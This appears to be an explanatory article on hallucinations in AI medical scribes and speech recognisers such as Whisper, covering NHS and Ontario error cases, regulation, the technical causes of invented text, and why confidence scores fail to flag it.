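Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of the cases Healthwatch collected. In one, a patient was told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, although the test result was "null demyelination". In another, the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. In a third, it recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

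All of these errors appeared in finished documents, and the reports don't identify which stage caused them. For example, a speech recogniser could have missed "null", or a language model could have dropped it while rewriting an unusual phrase.

The cases can't be used to estimate an error rate either. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults about their attitudes and 44 stories that people chose to send in. The stories do show that errors can get past the clinician's review. One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction, but someone without medical training might have believed it.

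An audit in Ontario tested more products, but on much less material. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes how the province's auditor general reviewed approved scribes' handling of two simulated consultations. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 products fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. These were again errors in the scribes' output as a whole. Two consultations are too few to rank the products, but they exposed failures in almost half of them after the government had approved them.

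### The time that scribes save

Doctors still have good reasons to use AI scribes. An NHS evaluation covering more than 17,000 patient encounters found that clinicians spent 23.5 per cent more time interacting directly with patients and appointments were 8.2 per cent shorter. In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, Hassey and Gooch (2026) cite these figures without disputing them, but argue that doctors lose valuable thinking time when software writes the note.

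*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, included 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 80 per cent spent less time on documentation, 70 per cent reported a lower mental load and 55 per cent rated the output better than their standard notes. But 32 per cent saw errors often or always, and 14 per cent reported errors with significant or critical implications. The survey misses any errors that doctors overlooked in the finished notes.

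Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, and Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison. They cite two studies that compared finished AI notes with finished human ones. In one, by employees of a company that makes AI scribes, reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes on the same encounters. In the other, 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 humans on five standard cases, without knowing who had written each note. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies overall, and one of its contributors found a scribe's letter more accurate than earlier letters.

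### Regulation and the missing recording

In Britain, most scribes are not medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) bases the decision on a product's intended purpose. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) excludes a scribe from the device rules if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. The rules do apply if the scribe suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without review. They also apply to summarising software if its maker promotes it as guiding diagnosis and treatment.

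Before the MHRA's decision, companies had to register their scribes as Class I devices to join the NHS list of suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. Registration did not prove that a product was accurate, because Class I is the lowest category and needs no outside certification. But device makers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Doctors and patient advocates objected that the decision relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*.

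Some other countries make a similar distinction, and others have yet to make one. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator exempts scribes that only transcribe but regulates those that generate a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026 and invited comments until October. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), Ontario's auditor general recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note before it enters the record.

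NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to check every note. Once a clinician has approved the summary, the guidance allows a hospital or practice to delete both the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy. The wording NHS England provides for doctors to use with patients includes a promise to delete the recording after the clinician's check. If a patient requests a copy of their data while the recording still exists, the organisation should pause the deletion.

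If the recording has been deleted, a patient who later finds an instruction to continue Prozac in their notes may have only their own memory and the doctor's to check it against. Deletion does protect privacy, since consultations contain some of the most private things people say and a leak could do serious harm. Keeping every recording also wouldn't make every note accurate, because listening to a whole consultation again would take more time than the transcript saved.

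Recordings would be more useful for settling disputes and for auditing a sample of notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on error rates and to audit clinical documentation continually. It also tells them to ask how long a product keeps audio, but sets no minimum period. An auditor who has only the finished notes can find contradictions and missing sections, but can't detect a plausible drug that nobody mentioned. Keeping the audio from a random sample of consultations would let auditors detect such errors, and the guidance allows this but doesn't require it.

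## Why does a model fill a silent or unclear stretch with a fluent sentence?

Much of the text Whisper produces from noise is typical of online videos. Besides "thanks for watching", Barański and colleagues found that it transcribed recordings without speech as "hello everyone welcome to my channel", "transcript emily beynon" and "subtitles by steamteamextra". They attribute these phrases largely to training on video transcripts.

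### Subtitles as training data

To train Whisper, Radford and colleagues cut their internet audio into 30-second segments and paired each one with the part of the transcript that fell within it. A subtitler's credit usually appears when nobody is speaking, often over closing music, so a segment can pair music with a line of text that training treats as the correct transcript. Badly timed subtitles can also pair the words of a spoken sign-off with silence. Radford and colleagues found many misaligned transcripts when they inspected sources on which an early model had made many errors. They removed the low-quality sources they identified, but some bad pairs probably remained.

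If enough training examples paired the music at the end of a video with the words "thank you for watching", that phrase would be a sensible prediction for such music, but it is wrong for the hold music on a phone call.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial because OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders can't count the pairs. The phrases differ between languages as subtitles would. Zolkepli lists a Russian "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". He also compared Whisper's outputs with a list of known hallucinations. On his recordings without speech, 53.6 per cent of large-v3's outputs matched an entry exactly, compared with roughly 20 per cent on clips with speech. But much of the list came from Whisper's own output over noise, so the matches show that the phrases recur but don't show where Whisper learned them.

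More direct evidence comes from speaker names, which Whisper learned to invent from its training transcripts. During development, it tended to write names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Many of the transcripts labelled the speaker, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. Radford and colleagues then briefly trained the models on transcripts without speaker labels, and the invented names disappeared. A similar test for sign-offs would need training transcripts without them.

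Qwen2-Audio produces a different stock phrase. It is an audio language model (a large language model that accepts audio as input) that combines Whisper large-v3's encoder with its own text model. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) gave that text model unfinished output from the encoder's earlier layers for 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. For 390 of them, the text model's output included "Kids are talking by the door", which probably comes from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. Whisper has the same encoder but different stock phrases, so the choice of phrase seems to depend on what the part that writes the text learned.

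### Few examples of an empty transcript

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only a sample of the segments without speech. For those segments, they trained the decoder to produce a "no speech" token in place of the language token.

Whisper's training format may explain why it so rarely finishes transcribing a silent stretch without writing any words. In training, it learned to mark audio without speech by writing a "no speech" token in place of the language token. When a user sets the language in advance, as Barański and colleagues did, the software supplies the tokens for "English" and "transcribe" itself, so the decoder starts from a point that was probably almost always followed by words in training. This is an inference from the published format, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

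If a shortage of empty transcripts is part of the cause, adding more should help. Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, retrained Whisper large-v3-turbo on material that included non-speech clips from AudioSet. In Zolkepli's tests, the share of room-tone clips on which the model wrote words fell from 59.5 to 16.7 per cent after retraining, and the share of music clips fell from 96.7 to 31.0 per cent. The retraining also changed other things, including the balance of languages, so the empty transcripts may not account for all of the improvement.

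Zolkepli's experiments suggest that training on empty transcripts is not enough to stop a model from writing words when there is no speech. He retrained large-v3 for 1,000 steps on a mixture in which 77 per cent of the clips had an empty transcript. Every version that kept its accuracy on English audiobooks still wrote words on about 80 to 98 per cent of real recordings without speech. Longer training might have worked better, but a model that has learned to produce text from noise doesn't easily unlearn it.

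### One token after another

Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a wrong start is hard to undo, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that, for a stretch of hold music, the decoder gives a 30 per cent probability to ending at once and 40 per cent to "Thank". The software picks "Thank". The decoder then gives "you" 95 per cent, and gives 60 per cent to ending after that. The probability of the whole transcript "Thank you" is:

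0.40 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.23

That is lower than the 30 per cent for an empty transcript, but by then the software can no longer choose one. "You" is likely after "Thank" whatever the recording contains, just as "bowl" is likely after "In a large mixing".

Glazer and colleagues observed this kind of continuation when they gave Whisper's decoder the output of earlier encoder layers. For most of the first 22 of the encoder's 32 layers, the decoder wrote mostly nothing or stray punctuation. For layers 20 to 27, it sometimes wrote a grammatical sentence that began like the recording and then departed from it. When one speaker said, "Yes, I need repose. Many things have agitated me today," the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" from the output of layer 26.

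The first three words match the audio, and the rest is an ordinary way to finish the sentence. In this experiment, the decoder was more likely to invent fluent text when the signal was partly readable than when it was unreadable. The decoder never receives half-processed audio in normal use, but an unclear recording may have a similar effect.

It is less certain that picking one token at a time starts the invention. If it did, tracking several candidate transcripts should reduce hallucinations, because a transcript that stops in time could remain a candidate. But in Barański and colleagues' recordings of speech padded with noise, tracking five candidates instead of one raised the hallucination rate. Their breakdown implies that most of the increase came from stock phrases such as sign-offs, which rose from about 5 to 15 per cent of files, while loops stayed at about 15 per cent. The result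 may also depend on how the software compares candidates of different lengths, so it doesn't rule the explanation out.

### Earlier text and loops

Radford and colleagues warn that an inaccurate transcript of one 30-second window can also harm the transcription of later windows. Passing the previous window's transcript to the decoder helps with names and unfinished sentences, but it also gives the decoder any invented text in that transcript.

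In tests on seven collections of long recordings, carrying text forward lowered the average word error rate slightly, from 10.2 to 10.0 per cent. The rate fell on five collections and rose on two, including one called Meanwhile, where it went from 4.61 to 6.16 per cent. These figures cover all errors, so they don't show how many inventions carried over.

OpenAI's software has a partial safeguard. If a transcript has a low average token probability, or compresses so well that it must be repetitive, the software tries again with more randomness in its choice of tokens. Once the randomness reaches a set level, the software stops supplying the earlier text to the model.

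Context from earlier windows can't explain every failure on long audio. Barański and colleagues found that hallucinations in padded speech became much more common once a file exceeded 30 seconds, and suspected that the software's handling of multiple windows contributed. But in their test on noise alone, the hallucination rate rose steeply as clips lengthened to 30 seconds, which fits in a single window.

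According to Glazer and colleagues, loops can start when a speaker switches languages, when the audio is broken up or very noisy, or when the speech itself is repetitive. If someone says "hey" ten times, the transcript may contain the word hundreds of times. Each repetition gives the decoder a longer pattern to continue, which probably helps keep the loop going.

How the decoder uses the audio also matters. Glazer and colleagues took 102 recordings that tended to cause loops and replaced the output of individual decoder components with output recorded from clean speech. Replacing the cross-attention in layer 23, the part of that layer that draws on the encoder's output, stopped 76 per cent of the loops. Layer 18 accounted for another 13 per cent, and one of its 20 attention heads produced most of that effect. An attention head is a small component that assigns weights to its inputs and passes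 on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Replacing the parts that process the earlier text had no measurable effect.

The decoder may lose its place in the recording and keep returning to the same stretch. The experiment shows that these components help sustain loops, but not what first goes wrong.

### What happens inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of invented text in the decoder's self-attention heads, which process the tokens written so far. Each of large-v3's 32 decoder layers has 20 of these heads, numbered 0 to 19. For each number, the researchers switched off the head with that number, apparently in every layer at once, and ran the model on the 8,732 city-noise clips in UrbanSound8K.

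Switching off any of eight heads (0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11 and 19) reduced the hallucination rate. Switching off head 1 reduced it most, by more than 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe the other twelve as robust to noise because the rate rose without them. But the rate was 99.97 per cent before any head was switched off, so only about three more clips could have produced hallucinations.

Combinations of heads had larger effects, at some cost to accuracy on LibriSpeech audiobooks:

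| Heads switched off | Noise clips with any output | Word error rate, clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that three of the 20 heads account for over 75 per cent of the hallucinations. The experiment shows that those heads matter, and retraining only them also reduced the problem. But their effects aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together worked less well than switching off head 1 alone, and also switching off head 0 made the best combination less effective. The three heads are also counted per layer, so they amount to 96 of 640, and nothing in the design makes head 1 do the same thing in every layer.

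Over half of Whisper's outputs on these clips were the single word "so". The test therefore mainly shows which heads lead the decoder to write anything at all, and is weaker evidence of how it composes a long sentence. That may be why self-attention mattered here but had no measurable effect on loops.

Zolkepli's retraining experiments suggest that attention is only part of the mechanism. He adjusted only the attention layers in some versions of the model and also adjusted the feed-forward layers in others. Feed-forward layers process each position separately after attention has combined information across positions. The training material included both noise and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases. In all 15 comparisons with otherwise identical settings, the versions with adjusted feed-forward layers wrote words for fewer recordings that contained no speech, by a median of 13.3 percentage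 points. This advantage disappeared when he left the recordings of stock phrases out of the training material.

Whisper's decoder also seems to encode whether anyone is speaking. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 speech recordings and 400 other sounds, focusing on those Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A simple classifier that read the decoder's internal state at the last token separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28. The classifier may have picked up other differences between the collections, or traces of the stock phrases in the decoder's state. If the result holds more generally, though, the problem is more that the decoder writes despite this information than that Whisper fails to detect the absence of speech.

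### Losing the link to the audio

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested what happens when the encoder's output becomes unusable. They bypassed one encoder block at a time in two Nvidia recognisers, neither of which has a decoder like Whisper's. One is a transducer with 17 encoder blocks. The other has 18 and uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns text directly to short slices of audio and has no separate network for continuing a sentence.

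The automatic measure mainly flagged transcripts that shared no run of four words with the correct text. Bypassing a block in the middle of the encoder raised the share of flagged transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points under any recording condition. Bypassing the last block left the recognisers unable to turn the audio into the right words, and raised the share by 94 to 99 points in the CTC model and 42 to 88 points in the transducer.

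With the last block bypassed, the CTC model mostly wrote garble, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the transducer almost always looped. A language model judged 354 outputs from the study's various interventions and found no fluent fabrication. Only 120 of these came from bypassing the last block. Another 120 came from bypassing a middle block, which left nearly all transcripts on topic, and the other 114 came from tampering with the transducer's text network. Zero cases in 120 is still strong evidence that fluent fabrication is uncommon when these two models lose their last block.

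Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the link to the audio is necessary for a fluent hallucination but not sufficient. The experiment supports the claim that it isn't sufficient. The claim that it's necessary is close to true by definition, since a sentence that follows the audio isn't a hallucination.

Inventing a fluent sentence presumably also requires a component that can produce one without help from the audio. Whisper's large decoder can do this, and it produced the sentence about the bathroom when Glazer and colleagues interfered with the encoder. But the two experiments damaged the signal in different ways, so the decoder may not be the only reason the results differed.

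### Do larger language models invent more?

If fluent invented sentences depend on the component that writes the text, a more powerful language model might make the problem worse. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined recognisers in which a speech encoder feeds a language model. The language model receives the audio and the text so far as one sequence, so it can attend to either.

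For ordinary words, attention went mostly to the text in the early layers and shifted towards the audio in the later ones. For hallucinated words, it stayed overwhelmingly on the text in every layer. This is consistent with the model continuing its own sentence, but it doesn't show that the attention caused the error. Attention might also go to the text because the audio contains nothing useful at that point.

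A change to the model's design gives somewhat better evidence. Yan and colleagues added layers that process only the audio, along with a component that supplies timing information. The number of inserted words fell from 3.69 to 0.74 per cent of the word count of the correct transcripts. With the timing component alone, the figure was 3.50 per cent, so the audio-only layers seem to have helped.

Yan and colleagues also report that the hallucination rate rose with the size of the language model, from 8.69 per cent with 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 10.64 per cent with 360 million and 12.76 per cent with 1.7 billion. These figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines the rate as hallucinated words divided by words in the correct transcript and counts hallucinated words as a kind of insertion. But its basic model has a hallucination rate of 52.01 per cent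 and an insertion rate of 3.69 per cent, which is impossible under that definition.

The rate may really be a share of the inserted words. If so, an increase wouldn't necessarily mean more invented text, because the larger models made fewer errors overall. Their word error rate on the same recordings fell from 6.58 to 4.69 per cent.

For a broader comparison, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, silenced 30 per cent of the audio in about 26,000 recordings of people reading prompts, then counted the words each recogniser inserted. The last four models in the table use a large language model as the decoder. The third column shows how heavily each of these compresses the audio before the language model receives it.

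| Recogniser | Parameters | Audio compression | Inserted words | Share from loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 0.24 billion | – | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 billion | – | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | Low | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen | 2.5 billion | Medium | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite Speech 2B | 2 billion | High | 7,689 | About half |
| Granite Speech 8B | 8 billion | High | 10,187 | About half |

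Size alone doesn't explain these results. The larger Whisper model inserted far fewer words than the smaller one, while the larger Granite model inserted about a third more. Among the models built on a large language model, looping increased with audio compression, which Ginjala and colleagues consider more important than size. But the models also had different training data, and the researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate the effect of this. They also let Whisper write up to 440 tokens per recording and the others only 256, so its loops could run longer. That could account for only a small part of the 38-fold gap between Whisper small and Qwen3-ASR.

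Undamaged recordings of Indian-accented English show no consistent effect of model size either. The rate of inserted words was 3.22 per cent for Whisper small, 1.53 per cent for medium and 9.62 per cent for large-v3. The larger Granite model did worse than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3-ASR model did better. With only 511 recordings, a few long loops may have greatly raised the large-v3 figure.

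A bigger language model may still increase a different error, replacing an unexpected word with a likelier one that sounds similar. Glazer and colleagues tested for this error with 700 synthetic sentences containing phrases such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 cases, and Qwen2-Audio, which has the same encoder and a much larger text model, did so in 251. These errors are misheard words rather than invented sentences, and the two models also differ in their training.

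### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Developers often run Whisper on untranscribed recordings and train a new speech recogniser, called the student, on the transcripts. This is a form of distillation, and it produced Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper. Nvidia also used Whisper's transcripts to build Granary, a collection of transcribed speech in 25 languages, and trained Canary-1B-v2 and version 3 of Parakeet-TDT on it.

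Developers usually remove bad transcripts before training a student model on the rest. Zolkepli argues that this filtering cleans the data but preserves the fault. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter discards the clip, so the student is never trained on that clip with the correct, empty transcript. It learns from the cases that Whisper got right and, in Zolkepli's view, inherits Whisper's behavior everywhere else.

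The first part of this argument follows from how the filters work. Zolkepli's paper does not include a test of the claim about inheritance. He measures three OpenAI models and two Malay versions of Whisper, but none of the student models he names. He also describes an exception, Canary-1B-v2, for which Nvidia added non-speech audio to the training data specifically to reduce hallucinations.

It is also unclear how a student model could learn a behavior from examples that don't contain it. A student trained only on filtered transcripts has no examples of what Whisper wrote over music. It may still write something there, because it too has few examples of an empty transcript, but nothing in its training would particularly favor Whisper's phrases. It could pick those up from hallucinations that the filter missed, or from parts of the model copied directly from Whisper.

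The evidence on student models is thin and mixed. Wang and colleagues cite the Distil-Whisper paper as finding that Distil-Whisper was less prone to hallucination on long recordings than the original model, the opposite of what we would expect if students simply inherited their teachers' errors. But long recordings of speech are a different test from music or silence. In the HALAS annotations of earnings calls, recognisers from OpenAI and Nvidia invented some of the same phrases, but these included everyday expressions such as "okay" and "thank you", which models could easily learn independently.

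Running Whisper and its students on the same recordings without speech would help settle the question. If a student wrote the same unusual subtitle credits as Whisper, that would be good evidence that it had inherited them, especially if its other training data contained no such credits. If it wrote different phrases, a shortage of empty transcripts in its training data would be a more likely explanation.

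## Why does the system report high confidence in words it did not hear?

A recogniser's confidence score usually comes from the same token probabilities that produced the transcript. Most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict from the words before them, so an invented sentence can still score highly. The score therefore often fails where it would be most useful, since a low score could prompt the reader to check the recording.

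### How averaging hides a doubtful start

Whisper's usual score is the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote. With X for the audio and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens, it is:

average log-probability = [log P(y₁ | X) + log P(y₂ | y₁, X) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)] / n

The logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so a score near zero means that nearly every token had a high probability. Whisper's software treats a score below −1.0 as a failure, which corresponds to a typical probability below 37 per cent per token.

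Suppose that Whisper writes "Thank you for watching." over hold music. These probabilities are made up for illustration:

| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| you | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| for | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| watching | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Average | | −0.30 |

The average is far above the cut-off. Nearly all the doubt is in the first token, "Thank", where the decoder gave 70 per cent of the probability to other options. Each later probability is conditional on the text before it, so none of them reflects that doubt.

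Multiplying the five probabilities gives only 22 per cent for the whole text, but the average log probability corresponds to 74 per cent per token. With the other four tokens unchanged, the average would drop below −1.0 only if the probability of "Thank" fell below 1 per cent. A longer invention can score even higher, since ten more tokens at 95 per cent each would raise the average to −0.13.

Real output has the same pattern. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for developers, presents token log-probabilities as a way to understand a model's confidence. Its sample transcript, from GPT-4o Transcribe, reads "Hey, my knee is hurting and I want to see the doctor tomorrow ideally." The probability is 35 per cent for "Hey", 56 per cent for "ideally" and above 95 per cent for everything else, so the average log-probability is about −0.1.

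Nothing suggests that this transcript is wrong, but the 99.9998 per cent confidence in "doctor" is hard to interpret because "I want to see the" already makes that word likely in a sentence about a painful knee. The same page has a Whisper sample about a popular beach, with an average score of −0.29. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that sentence from the invented sign-off.

### Why Whisper's silence rule lets inventions through

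By default, Whisper's software drops a segment as silent only if the probability of the "no speech" token is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1.0. OpenAI combined the two conditions because the no-speech probability alone did not reliably identify silence. With both conditions, the software keeps real speech that the decoder transcribed with high confidence, even if the no-speech probability is wrongly high, but it also keeps text that the decoder invented with high confidence. If the no-speech probability for the hold music were 0.95, the software would still keep "Thank you for watching", because its average log-probability of −0.30 is above −1.0.

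The first condition often fails as well. Aparin and colleagues note that the no-speech probability can stay unexpectedly low while Whisper writes text over noise. When they applied the default rule to 26,963 test clips, nearly all without speech, it kept 86.8 per cent of the clips for Whisper large-v3 and 72.6 per cent for the much smaller Whisper small.

Some of those clips contained voices or music, but this explains little of the result. When Aparin and colleagues removed them from one of their three collections, the share that the rule kept for large-v3 fell only from 75.0 to 73.6 per cent. They counted the outputs that passed the rule but did not read them, so the figures may include trivial outputs such as a full stop.

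OpenAI's reference page gives the no-speech threshold as 1.0 instead of 0.6. No probability can be higher than 1.0, so a developer who followed the page literally would never drop a segment.

If the rule's thresholds are badly chosen, a better combination of the same numbers might work. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* by training a simple classifier on three statistics from Whisper's decoding: the average log-probability, the no-speech probability and the compression ratio, which is high for repetitive text. They used the hand-labelled HALAS earnings calls, where 23.8 per cent of large-v3's transcripts contain a hallucination.

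The classifier reached an F1 of 23.6 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really are hallucinations, with recall, the share of all hallucinations that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both measures are high. Flagging every transcript would give a better score, about 38 per cent across the whole collection. Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the three statistics can't separate hallucinations from the general effects of poor audio.

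The result may slightly understate how useful the statistics are. Most of the training transcripts had no hallucinations, and a classifier trained on such data tends to flag too few, which lowers its F1 even if it ranks transcripts better than chance. HALAS also excludes recordings without speech, so the no-speech probability had little to detect. But invented words are harder for a reader to spot when they appear beside real speech, and Whisper's statistics were of very little help in detecting them there.

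### More accurate words, less accurate scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if words scored at 80 per cent are correct about 80 per cent of the time. An early experiment with encoder-decoder recognisers found that a change can make a recogniser more accurate without making its scores more trustworthy.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks. They then added a separate language model, whose probabilities helped to choose between candidate transcripts. To judge the confidence scores, they used normalised cross-entropy (NCE), which compares them with a baseline that gives every word the same score, equal to the overall share of correct words:

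NCE = (baseline's penalty − scores' penalty) / baseline's penalty

The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. Perfect scores give an NCE of 1, scores no better than the baseline give 0, and worse scores give a negative number. The last column shows results for a trained confidence module, a small extra network that Li and colleagues built to replace the recogniser's raw probabilities.

| | Word error rate | NCE, raw probabilities | NCE, trained module |
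|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 7.5% | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| With a language model | 6.8% | 0.103 | 0.337 |

The language model removed about one error in eleven, but the NCE of the raw probabilities fell by more than half. The same thing happened on harder audiobook recordings and on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. Li and colleagues calculated these figures after adjusting the raw probabilities using other recordings. Before that adjustment, the recogniser's NCE on the easier audiobooks was −0.180 even without the language model.

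The ranking of the words hardly changed, so the language model mainly made their confidence scores less accurate. Li and colleagues do not establish why. The size of the drop may not carry over to current systems, since Whisper learned its language prior together with everything else rather than having one added afterwards. The experiment does show that a stronger prior can make the transcribed words more accurate while making their confidence scores less accurate.

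Whisper's confidence scores also vary with how much training audio it had in a language. Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond WER*, ran Whisper large-v2 on about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages, from Basque, with 21 hours of training audio, to German, with 13,344. The average probability of the chosen tokens rose with training hours. Accuracy rose too, so the higher scores may be justified, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether the scores matched accuracy. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of training audio in the language as much as an unclear recording.

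Confidence scores fail most clearly in loud noise. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested Whisper medium on 400 sentences at 29 levels of noise. The noise had the rhythm and frequencies of speech but no words. Accuracy began to fall quickly once the noise was louder than the voice, but calibration broke down only when the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the voice. Beyond that point, 10 to 20 per cent of all tokens were wrong even though the model gave them a probability of at least 0.7.

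Huo and colleagues then corrected the scores. One small network identified tokens whose confidence scores were probably too high, and another calculated how much to lower them. In heavy noise, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 58 per cent, and the share of high-confidence wrong tokens fell from 11.1 to 6.6 per cent.

The correction brought the confidence scores closer to the true accuracy on average, but it barely helped to tell right tokens from wrong ones. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the uncorrected scores accepted 28.8 per cent of the wrong tokens and rejected 28.8 per cent of the right ones. After the correction, both figures were 27.8 per cent, a difference that an editor using the scores to find errors would hardly have noticed.

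These results are about ordinary errors. Huo and colleagues first removed obvious hallucinations, using signs such as a low average log-probability and a high no-speech probability. A fluent hallucination with a good score would have passed that filter, but they didn't count such cases separately.

### Training a network to spot wrong words

The module that Li and colleagues built in 2020 is a single layer that adds 0.4 per cent to the recogniser's size. For each token, it receives the decoder's internal state and the information the decoder has drawn from the audio. They trained it on the recogniser's own transcripts, with a target of 1 for each correct token and 0 for each wrong one. As the table shows, its NCE barely fell when they added the language model, though they also gave the module the language model's probabilities.

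*Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a Mandarin example. A speaker mentioned East Carolina University in the United States, and the recogniser got the first character wrong. The raw probability for that character was 0.90, while a trained confidence module gave it 0.04. This comparison may overstate the module's advantage, because the raw probability came from a recogniser early in its training.

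The recogniser also left out a character from "Carolina", which the ordinary module could not score because it scores only the characters in the transcript. Its average score for the phrase was 86 per cent, although only 78 per cent of the characters were correct. Shi and colleagues built a version that estimates from the audio how many characters there should be. It scored the gap at 0.05, which lowered the average to 77 per cent.

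More recently, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) used a much larger scorer in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*. They replaced the last layer of a copy of Whisper so that the copy takes a recording with a finished transcript and returns one score per word. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of English in which they had marked each transcribed word as right or wrong.

They measured ranking with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct word gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

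| Recordings | Raw probabilities | Small module | Retrained Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.922 |
| Dinner parties | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.898 |
| European Parliament | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.773 |

The small module, of the type Li and colleagues designed, did worse than the raw probabilities on the parliamentary speeches, so a trained scorer doesn't always work well on new material. The retrained Whisper did better than the raw probabilities on all nine collections that Aggarwal and colleagues tried. It also worked on transcripts from another company's recogniser, raising the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.938. However, it requires running a second large model over every recording.

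All of these scorers learn from the same kind of label, which marks whether the recogniser got a word right. If the sound of a word is lost and the recogniser guesses it correctly from context, the word is labelled "right", just like one that came through clearly. Training therefore rewards a scorer for using the audio to predict errors, but not for giving a guessed word a lower score than a clearly recorded word that is equally likely to be correct.

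### Entropy scores

A cheaper approach uses all the probabilities at each step instead of only the highest. If the chosen token has a probability of 50 per cent, the rest may belong to one rival or be scattered over thousands. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, turned entropy into a confidence score that needs no training. Their preferred version gives extra weight to unlikely tokens and scores each word by its least certain part, because averaging could obscure a single doubtful part. On audiobooks, it was up to two times better at finding wrong words than a score based on the highest token probability with a CTC recogniser, and up to four times better with a transducer.

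The advantage nearly disappeared on recordings of pure noise, where the CTC model invented 0.40 words per second and the transducer 0.43. Laptev and Ginsburg set the threshold to reject 5 per cent of the correct words in real speech. At that setting, the preferred score caught 37.7 per cent of the CTC model's invented words, while the plain highest probability caught 36.8 per cent. With the transducer, the entropy scores caught between 21 and 39 per cent, so most of the words invented by either model passed a test that had worked well on ordinary errors.

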